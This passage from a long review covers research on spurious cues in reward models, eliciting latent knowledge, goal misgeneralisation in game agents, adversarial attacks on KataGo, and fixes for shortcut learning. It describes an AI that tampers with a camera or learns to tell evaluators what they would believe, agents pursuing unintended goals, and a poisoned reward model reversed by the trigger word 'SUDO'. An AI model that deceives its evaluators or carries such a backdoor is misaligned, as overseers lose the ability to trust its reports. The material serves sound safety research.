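| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM ranked pairs nearly as well as the standard model, but the language model trained on its scores lost almost 19 points. During training, the predicted reward and the share of correct answers diverged sharply. This is good evidence that a two-point gap in ranking accuracy is a poor guide to results after optimisation. It is only weak evidence against InfoRM in general, because researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

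CausalRM splits the network's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second scorer is trained to predict the labellers' choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make that impossible. Other loss terms limit how much information the part used for the score can hold and require the two parts together to preserve the original summary.

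The team tested this by planting a cue in human comparisons of chatbot answers. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did so independently, the preferred answer was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test pairs, preferred and rejected answers each had a 30% chance of having the phrase. The standard reward model ranked 59.2% of these pairs correctly, 11.4 points less than a standard model trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM ranked 70.6% correctly, 1.7 points less than it did without the phrase.

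It is unclear why the method should separate a cue from quality. It presumably helped that the planted phrase did not predict every choice. If it had, a network could have put the phrase in the scoring part and still satisfied every term in the loss.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the intended factors under either of two sets of conditions. In the first, developers have a proxy for the spurious cue, such as answer length, that varies enough to reveal everything related to the cue. In the second, they have several labellers who all respond to every intended factor and have no spurious factor in common. If every labeller favours confident answers, a learner cannot distinguish confidence from quality using the comparisons alone.

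Existing reward models also react to changes that shouldn't matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports tests on four of them, starting from pairs of answers that each model ranked correctly. In one test, the experimenters calculated which words most influenced the difference in scores, then had GPT-4o reword the answers at those points without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking reversed. In another, they added a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be harmful, and a sentence to the worse one praising it as helpful and safe.

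Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has top results on a standard test of reward models, initially ranked 61.9% of a set of pairs about harmlessness correctly. Rewording reversed 41.0% of those correct rankings, and adding sentences reversed 36.0%. For Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety, the same changes reversed 53.2% and 76.0%. A third model was trained on data in which 10% of the examples had been deliberately poisoned. Putting the single word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

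The experimenters searched for wording that reversed rankings, so ordinary rewording would reverse fewer. But reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score, so the rewording results are a reason to worry about similar errors during training. The results from added sentences are less convincing, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a statement that it is harmful.

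The same work includes a detector for altered pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal activity as thousands of features, few of them active at once. For the Skywork model, the detector was 94.6% accurate when GPT-4o had done the rewording and 72.5% when Claude had, so it had probably learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style. A correction based on the same features restored 81.3% of the rankings reversed by the added sentences, but only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording.

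### Asking for the reason

Labellers could also explain their choices. Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulated scenes with two cubes, where the robot should always handle the larger one. Their method, ReCouPLe, received each preference along with the reason for it, "the cube is larger". The larger cube was always red in the training data for picking up a cube and always blue in the data for pushing one. The team then swapped the colours.

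ReCouPLe uses a fixed language model to turn the reason given for a preference into a direction in the network's internal representation space. It splits the representation of each movement into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. In the stricter of its two versions, training requires the first part to explain the preference by itself and the second to add the same amount to both movements' scores.

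The table shows how often each reward model, using camera images, ranked pairs correctly in the picking task. The four-task version added placing and pulling, with the larger cube blue in one and red in the other.

| Training | Original colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 87.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 84.7% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
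| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 98.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

Without reasons, the two-task model usually chose the smaller cube after the swap, even though its task description mentioned "the larger cube". In a version that used numerical measurements instead of images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task brought only marginal gains without reasons, while ReCouPLe kept improving and reached 91.3%. With 1,000 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe reached 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did.

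Nothing in ReCouPLe specifies that "larger" refers to size. With only the picking task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and fit every comparison. The sentence helps because the same sentence also accompanies the pushing task, where the larger cube is blue, so colour alone can't explain both. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the variety of tasks, which also helped the model without reasons.

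A program generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. People may not know why they preferred something, or may give a reason that sounds better than the real one.

### When the evaluator is wrong

A reward model that predicted people's judgments perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people. The footage might look perfect because the plan involves tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen.

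The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is safe. They add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the right answer in every training case, so they have the same loss. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves no visible trace, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

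Getting an AI to report what it has worked out, including facts that people can't check, is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state it formally. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. An evaluator rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Their main theorem has three conditions:

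1. The reward depends only on the agent's answers and on facts that the developers can observe.
2. The evaluator is right in all the training conditions but wrong in at least one other.
3. Training is indifferent between all agents that earn the highest possible expected reward in the training conditions. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training and earn full reward, but they lead to different answers where the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes in training. An agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or how the engineer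 would label it, and these predictions differ when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to find.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, a second theorem reaches the stronger conclusion that every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Suppose the engineer always misses one kind of fault, which occurs in 5% of the training examples. An agent that reports those faults loses reward on 5% of the examples, while an evaluation simulator loses none. More training on the same examples would only increase the pressure to copy the engineer. Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't predict them.

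The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the main theorem, which rules out certainty but gives no probability of failure. The proof relies heavily on the third condition, that training could produce any agent with a perfect record, because it then only has to show that one of those agents is dishonest. Real training has an inductive bias, which could favour honest or dishonest agents. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translation is the most natural solution, since the AI has already worked out what is happening, but they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Simulation might be easy for a language model, because it has been trained extensively to predict what people would write.

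Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one variable. An advanced AI might use concepts with no human equivalent, which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

Despite the theorem, developers can make honesty more likely. They can set up cases where they know the truth but an ordinary evaluator would be fooled, such as camera tampering they arranged themselves, and reward the right answer. This removes the tie for those cases, though some facts will probably always be out of reach. They can also look for training methods whose bias favours honest agents. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out feedback based on the agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work.

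## Learned goals and value estimates in agents

The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments maximised a faulty reward. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward was correct throughout training.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its current observation into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to favor actions that led to more reward. A *value function* estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from a given situation. Many methods train both together so that they can reinforce actions that turn out better than estimated.

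The agent receives rewards only in the situations it meets during training. If two goals lead to the same actions in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, as "tank" and "cloud" both fit the photographer's labels. Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma that training in such an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike an agent that exploits a faulty reward and scores highly on it, an agent with a misgeneralised goal gets a low score on the reward that trained it.

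### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first controlled demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The team used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. A program generated widely varied training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent usually ignored it and competently reached the end of the level.

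This is hard to tell from the agent's score, because the coin is often on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The agent could owe this small advantage entirely to avoiding monsters and lava better. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than this predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

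The value function had also learned the wrong thing. Across 950 game images, its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The team then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right and the value function had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

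Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and higher percentages helped more. These levels are minority examples, because an agent that runs past the coin in one of them loses the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere in it.

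Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the top right corner every time, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

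### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that misses the coin might be lost rather than pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following a fixed rule that has no goal. They average the path's probability over many possible goals, and separately over many possible rules. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but the average is higher for the goals than for the rules.

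They tested this on a small grid where the possible goals were the accessible squares. For a path to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after the team moved its starting point, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments get larger.

Researchers can instead guess which unintended goal an agent has learned and measure how well the agent achieves it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for several maze tasks, without using the guessed goal in training, and concluded that agents scoring poorly on the intended goal were still capable enough to pursue the guessed one. One task came from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which opening a chest used up a key and earned the agent a reward. Training mazes had twice as many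 chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The later study's test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its goals. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, using a convolutional network that took an image of the maze as input. Each maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step.

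The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. The main analysis included all 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

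For the tests, they added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices from the difference between two scores, as a reward model does with two answers. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and for 89.73% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

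Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But for an agent trained on red diamonds, red had more influence than the diamond shape. That exception may help explain why Langosco and colleagues seemed to find that colour mattered more. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether colour or shape dominates seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes.

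Goals from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage.

Earlier goals could also block new ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses ended up with a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. An agent that already goes to red objects does well in the second stage from the start, so it learns little about crosses. Similarly, animals learn little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food. Brown and Young compare the effect in agents with gradient starvation.

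### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates training on these numbers:

1. The value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
2. The higher an object's value, v, the more likely the simulated agent is to reach it. In a maze with only that object, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).
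3. Each training stage changes the ten numbers by gradient steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A penalty on overconfidence stops the changes when the goal's value reaches a fixed level.
4. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

A matrix determines how quickly the simulated agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown and Young fitted this matrix and two other settings, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of real agents. The same 57 numbers apply to every agent, so predicting a new agent's choices requires only its training history.

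A simplified calculation shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose all features start at zero and don't affect each other. The fitted learning speeds are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.43. In each stage, the goal's two features share the necessary increase in value in proportion to their learning speeds.

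| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Training on red diamonds already gives a red cross a value of 0.81, so the second stage has to add only 0.63. Crosses get 0.41 of that, less than half of what they would have got without the first stage. If the two goals shared no feature, the second stage would start from zero for both of its features and the order wouldn't matter. In the real agents, too, order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

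The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young counted only the runs in which the agent reached one of the objects. The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When its settings were fitted only to one-stage agents, its average error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a prediction that all outcomes were equally likely.

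The evidence that order matters is weaker. Across all the data, the average error was 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version that left out the order of the stages, and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage. What an agent has trained on therefore matters a lot, while the order makes a large difference only in some cases. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed and used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT are a reason to use several seeds, although the choice of seed is unlikely to explain patterns that hold across so many agents.

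### Go programs that misjudge circular groups

A value function can also be wrong in an agent that far outplays people. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The program then searches the positions that the promising moves lead to. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and its training signal, the result of the game, was correct.

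Go players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo surround one of the opponent's groups, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning many moves after the ring is beyond saving.

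The opponent won 97.3% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The opponent could still win when KataGo examined 10 million. A Go expert on the team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo still plays to win but misjudges who is winning, so its error differs from the wrong goal in CoinRun. But the cause resembles that of a shortcut. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects the network counts liberties by a method that works only for groups without a loop. For example, if the network passes a count from stone to stone, it might count the same liberties twice on the way round a ring. Such a method would be right in nearly every game KataGo plays against itself, because circular groups rarely appear there.

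In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the fault. KataGo's developers had already been using the first since December 2022, starting a small share of the training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions with circular groups. KataGo then defended well against the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that beat it.

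Their second method alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest opponent. The table shows how often opponents using circular groups beat the versions of KataGo that each method produced.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
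| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last round's opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained opponent needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. People see only subtle differences between these attacks, and those differences don't make the attacks harder for them to defend against.

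Another opponent used a trick that didn't involve a ring to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same under different repetition rules. The rule makes no difference in the vast majority of positions.

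For the third method, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This program also lost to attacks that used circular groups. They concluded that convolution wasn't the cause and that self-play was a likely remaining candidate.

Later results complicate both conclusions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In games that started with a circular group, the original opponent beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time, so self-play can't be the only cause. It beat the mixed network only 23.91% of the time, so architecture seems to matter too. However, Ju and colleagues didn't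 train a new opponent against the mixed network, and new opponents defeated Tseng and colleagues' defences.

Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (March 2026) that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the previously troublesome positions correctly, but he called the research problem "still unsolved". Circular groups vary in size, liberties, eyes (the empty points they enclose) and the groups around them, and some combinations still mislead the network. People often understand the idea after a few examples, but the network needs examples of a great many combinations. The KataGo project has also released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that this network misreads complicated fights less often, but doesn't report a test on circular groups.

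Adding a few unusual training examples helped much more in CoinRun than in Go. One simple rule, "go to the coin", covers every position of the coin, whereas the Go network seems to learn about circular groups one case at a time. The tests also differ in that Langosco and colleagues moved the coin at random, while a Go opponent searches for positions that the network still gets wrong, much as reinforcement learning finds answers that a reward model overrates.

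### From games to language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. The same reasoning applies to language models, since goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, even when the reward is correct. But the figures from games don't apply to language models, because the maze agents started from random weights and nobody could tell them what to look for, whereas a language model already has some concept of a coin and a user can ask it to fetch one.

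In one case from *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind's language model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for the values of any unknown variables. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Gopher asked questions even when an expression had no variables. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, instead of asking only when it needed to. The mistake is harmless, but it has the same structure as the coin agent's.

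In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, option A was always correct. This is a more direct test because the reward was right throughout training and several models still learned the wrong rule. But each question required a single answer, while an agent might take hundreds of steps towards a goal.

Developers train language models in several stages. If goals persist and block later ones in these models, as in Brown and Young's maze experiments, an unwanted goal from an early stage could survive later corrections. A good early goal could also survive a flawed later stage. The maze experiments can't show which is more likely, and a language model's goals may not divide neatly into features such as colour and shape.

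Small differences between the learned goal and the intended one could matter more over long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, warns that such a difference can affect many actions before anyone notices. Its example is feedback that rewards looking correct instead of completing the task. This may be a fault in the reward itself, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies a similar case. The survey's example is goal misgeneralisation only if the feedback was accurate in training and looking correct happened to coincide with being correct.

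The survey also considers models that score each step of an agent's reasoning and so could reveal an error before the final answer. The evidence for these models comes mainly from maths problems, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence doesn't show that they would detect an agent whose steps are all sound but lead to the wrong objective.

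## Trials of remedies

Trials of remedies also test explanations of the failure, because if changing one part of training makes a network use the intended concept instead of the cue, that part was contributing to the failure. Most of the trials use Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and report worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training scores between 60% and 75% on this measure, depending on each team's settings, so a remedy is best compared with its own team's baseline.

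### Changing the data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained the same pretrained ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022). When the background matched the bird in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 73.8% when the background matched in 95% of the pictures, and to 91.9% when it matched in half. The architecture, pretrained weights and search method were the same each time, so the match between birds and backgrounds in the training data accounts for most of the failure.

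Designers who can't get more minority examples can discard majority ones. Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so keeping equal numbers from all four groups leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 pictures. A network trained on such a subset still gets 89.1% accuracy on its worst group. The same method gains only three points on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the cue is a negation word such as "never". Discarding most of the data presumably does more harm when the task needs more examples.

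Another option is to remove the cue from the training inputs, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they repainted ImageNet pictures to make texture useless. A network trained on the repainted pictures classified mostly by shape, but Kirichenko and colleagues report that it got only 60.3% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, against 76.0% for a standard network. Texture helps identify objects in ordinary photographs, so a network that can't use it is less accurate on them. Training on a mixture of ordinary and repainted pictures kept accuracy at 74.6%, but the resulting network again relied more on texture than on shape.

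All of these changes require someone to know the cue. Randomising how the data are collected, as Dietterich advised after the trouble with the bubbles, doesn't require that knowledge, but it has to happen before anyone takes the pictures, and it can't remove a cue attached to the object, such as the drain in a treated patient's chest. The nearest thing to a controlled trial is CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

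### Giving some examples more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the loss on a small group is high. Suppose a tank detector has a loss of 0.05 on the majority examples and 3 on the minority examples, which make up 5% of the data. Its average loss is about 0.2. A detector with a loss of 0.3 on both groups has a higher average, so ordinary training selects the first detector, which fails on every tank in sunshine.

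Sagawa and colleagues tested an alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. The designers sort the training examples into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background, and training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. In the example, the highest group loss is 3 for the first detector and 0.3 for the second, so Group DRO selects the second.

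The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender.

| How training ended | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Hair, ordinary | Hair, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every training example fitted | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
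| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On the hair task, Group DRO did not help when the network could fit every training example. Once a network has memorised the minority examples, the loss of every group is close to zero, so Group DRO has no worst group to improve. A penalty on large weights at least a thousand times stronger than usual prevents this memorising. Ordinary training then fits the large groups at the expense of the small ones, while Group DRO has to find a rule that works for the small groups too. This fits the theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, in which a classifier uses the cue for the majority and memorises the exceptions. Neither Group DRO nor the stronger penalty would therefore have been enough by itself.

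Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. *Just Train Twice*, a method by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), tries to do without them:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the examples, repeating those on the list many times.

The method relies on the network's tendency to learn the cue first, which causes the original problem but also means that its early mistakes fall on the minority examples. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and they made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Swapping each listed picture for another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the method depends mainly on which groups the list contains. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions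 and the list stops being useful.

Across four tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. It requires choosing when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the examples that network got wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues made these choices using a validation set with group labels. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, the Waterbirds result fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled pictures was enough to restore the result, and a set half that size gave 76.0%. The method therefore needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO, but it still needs some, and to write them someone must already suspect that the classifier is relying on the background.

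### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer, which is usually linear, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network that classifies birds by the background might never have learned features of the birds themselves, or it might have learned them but given them too little weight.

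Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether their Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise the birds themselves by showing them the birds on a plain grey background. One network had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water during training. Its worst-group accuracy was 94% on the grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the original test. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned the bird features, but the background had more influence on its predictions in the original test.

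Their remedy, *Deep Feature Reweighting*, follows from this. They train a network as usual, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of examples in which all the groups are equally common, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The table compares worst-group accuracies that they collected or measured.

| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | MultiNLI | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
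| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | none |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | validation set |
| Discarding examples to equalise groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | training and validation sets |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | validation set |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | training and validation sets |

Retraining one layer does about as well as retraining the whole network with Group DRO. In these tasks, the network had already learned useful features, so the error was mostly in how it weighted them.

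The bird features might have come from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds. To check, the team trained networks from random weights on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit always indicated the class, the networks scored 0% on pictures whose two halves conflicted. A new last layer could still recover the harder half well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did worse with cars and trucks unless the training set included some exceptions to the digit pattern. Gradient starvation may therefore occur when the cue is perfect and the intended feature is much harder to learn, but networks often learn features that their answers don't reflect.

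Retraining only the last layer only partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. A standard ImageNet network classified pictures by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on repainted pictures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch beside the mole, and none of the malignant ones did. They added patches to some malignant images to make a balanced set of 240, then retrained the last layer on it. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant cases without a patch, but fell from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign cases without a patch.

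Neither group contains a patch, so those two changes can't be due only to the network ignoring patches. Benign cases outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so the balanced set probably just made the classifier more likely to predict "malignant". Le and colleagues also found individual neurons that responded to the mole when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only scale such a neuron's whole output, so it can't separate the response to the mole from the response to the patch.

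### Looking for what stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* in 2019 for data that come from several sources, or environments. A coincidental correlation with the label may be stronger in one environment than in another, while the intended feature should relate to the label in the same way in all of them. The method searches for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

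*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two yes/no features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on colour, the better predictor in both. But the best weight for colour in the first environment is too high for the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The best weight for shape is the same in each, so invariant risk minimization selects shape. In a new environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape-based classifier's stays at 75%.

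Finding such features exactly is computationally very hard. The practical version uses a weaker test, penalising the network if multiplying all of its outputs by some number would lower the loss in any environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this can backfire. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the correlation between colour and label reverses after training, the ideal method has a squared-error loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and the practical version 0.38. All three still give the same yes/no answers in this example, but the practical version relies on colour more than ordinary training does.

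A more basic difficulty is that invariant risk minimization needs many training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with unlimited data in which some features keep their relation to the label and others change with the environment. In the linear case, the method finds the right rule if there are more environments than changeable features. With fewer, it relies on changeable features, and a rule that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the right one. In the non-linear case, the paper describes a network that looks almost perfect in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained one when the new environment is different enough. Photographs have a great many changeable features, but few data sets come from hundreds of labelled sources.

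The designers must also know which environment each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant, ZIN, that infers the environments from auxiliary information about each example. For the tank photographs, this might be the date. Neither version would have helped the army if every photographer had found tanks only under cloud, because cloud would then have been as invariant a feature as the tanks themselves.

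### Asking which rule was meant

In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, building classifiers that detect when their examples fit several concepts and request clarification, as a person looking at the army's photographs might. They called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. In their version of the tank story, the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They wanted it to detect that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to request clarification only when necessary.

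The closest existing method was "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK. The learner keeps every rule that fits the evidence, and if those rules agree about a new input, it outputs their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", a person supplies the label, and the learner drops the rules that were wrong. When the set of candidate rules is small, this method is guaranteed to ask only a limited number of questions and make no serious mistakes.

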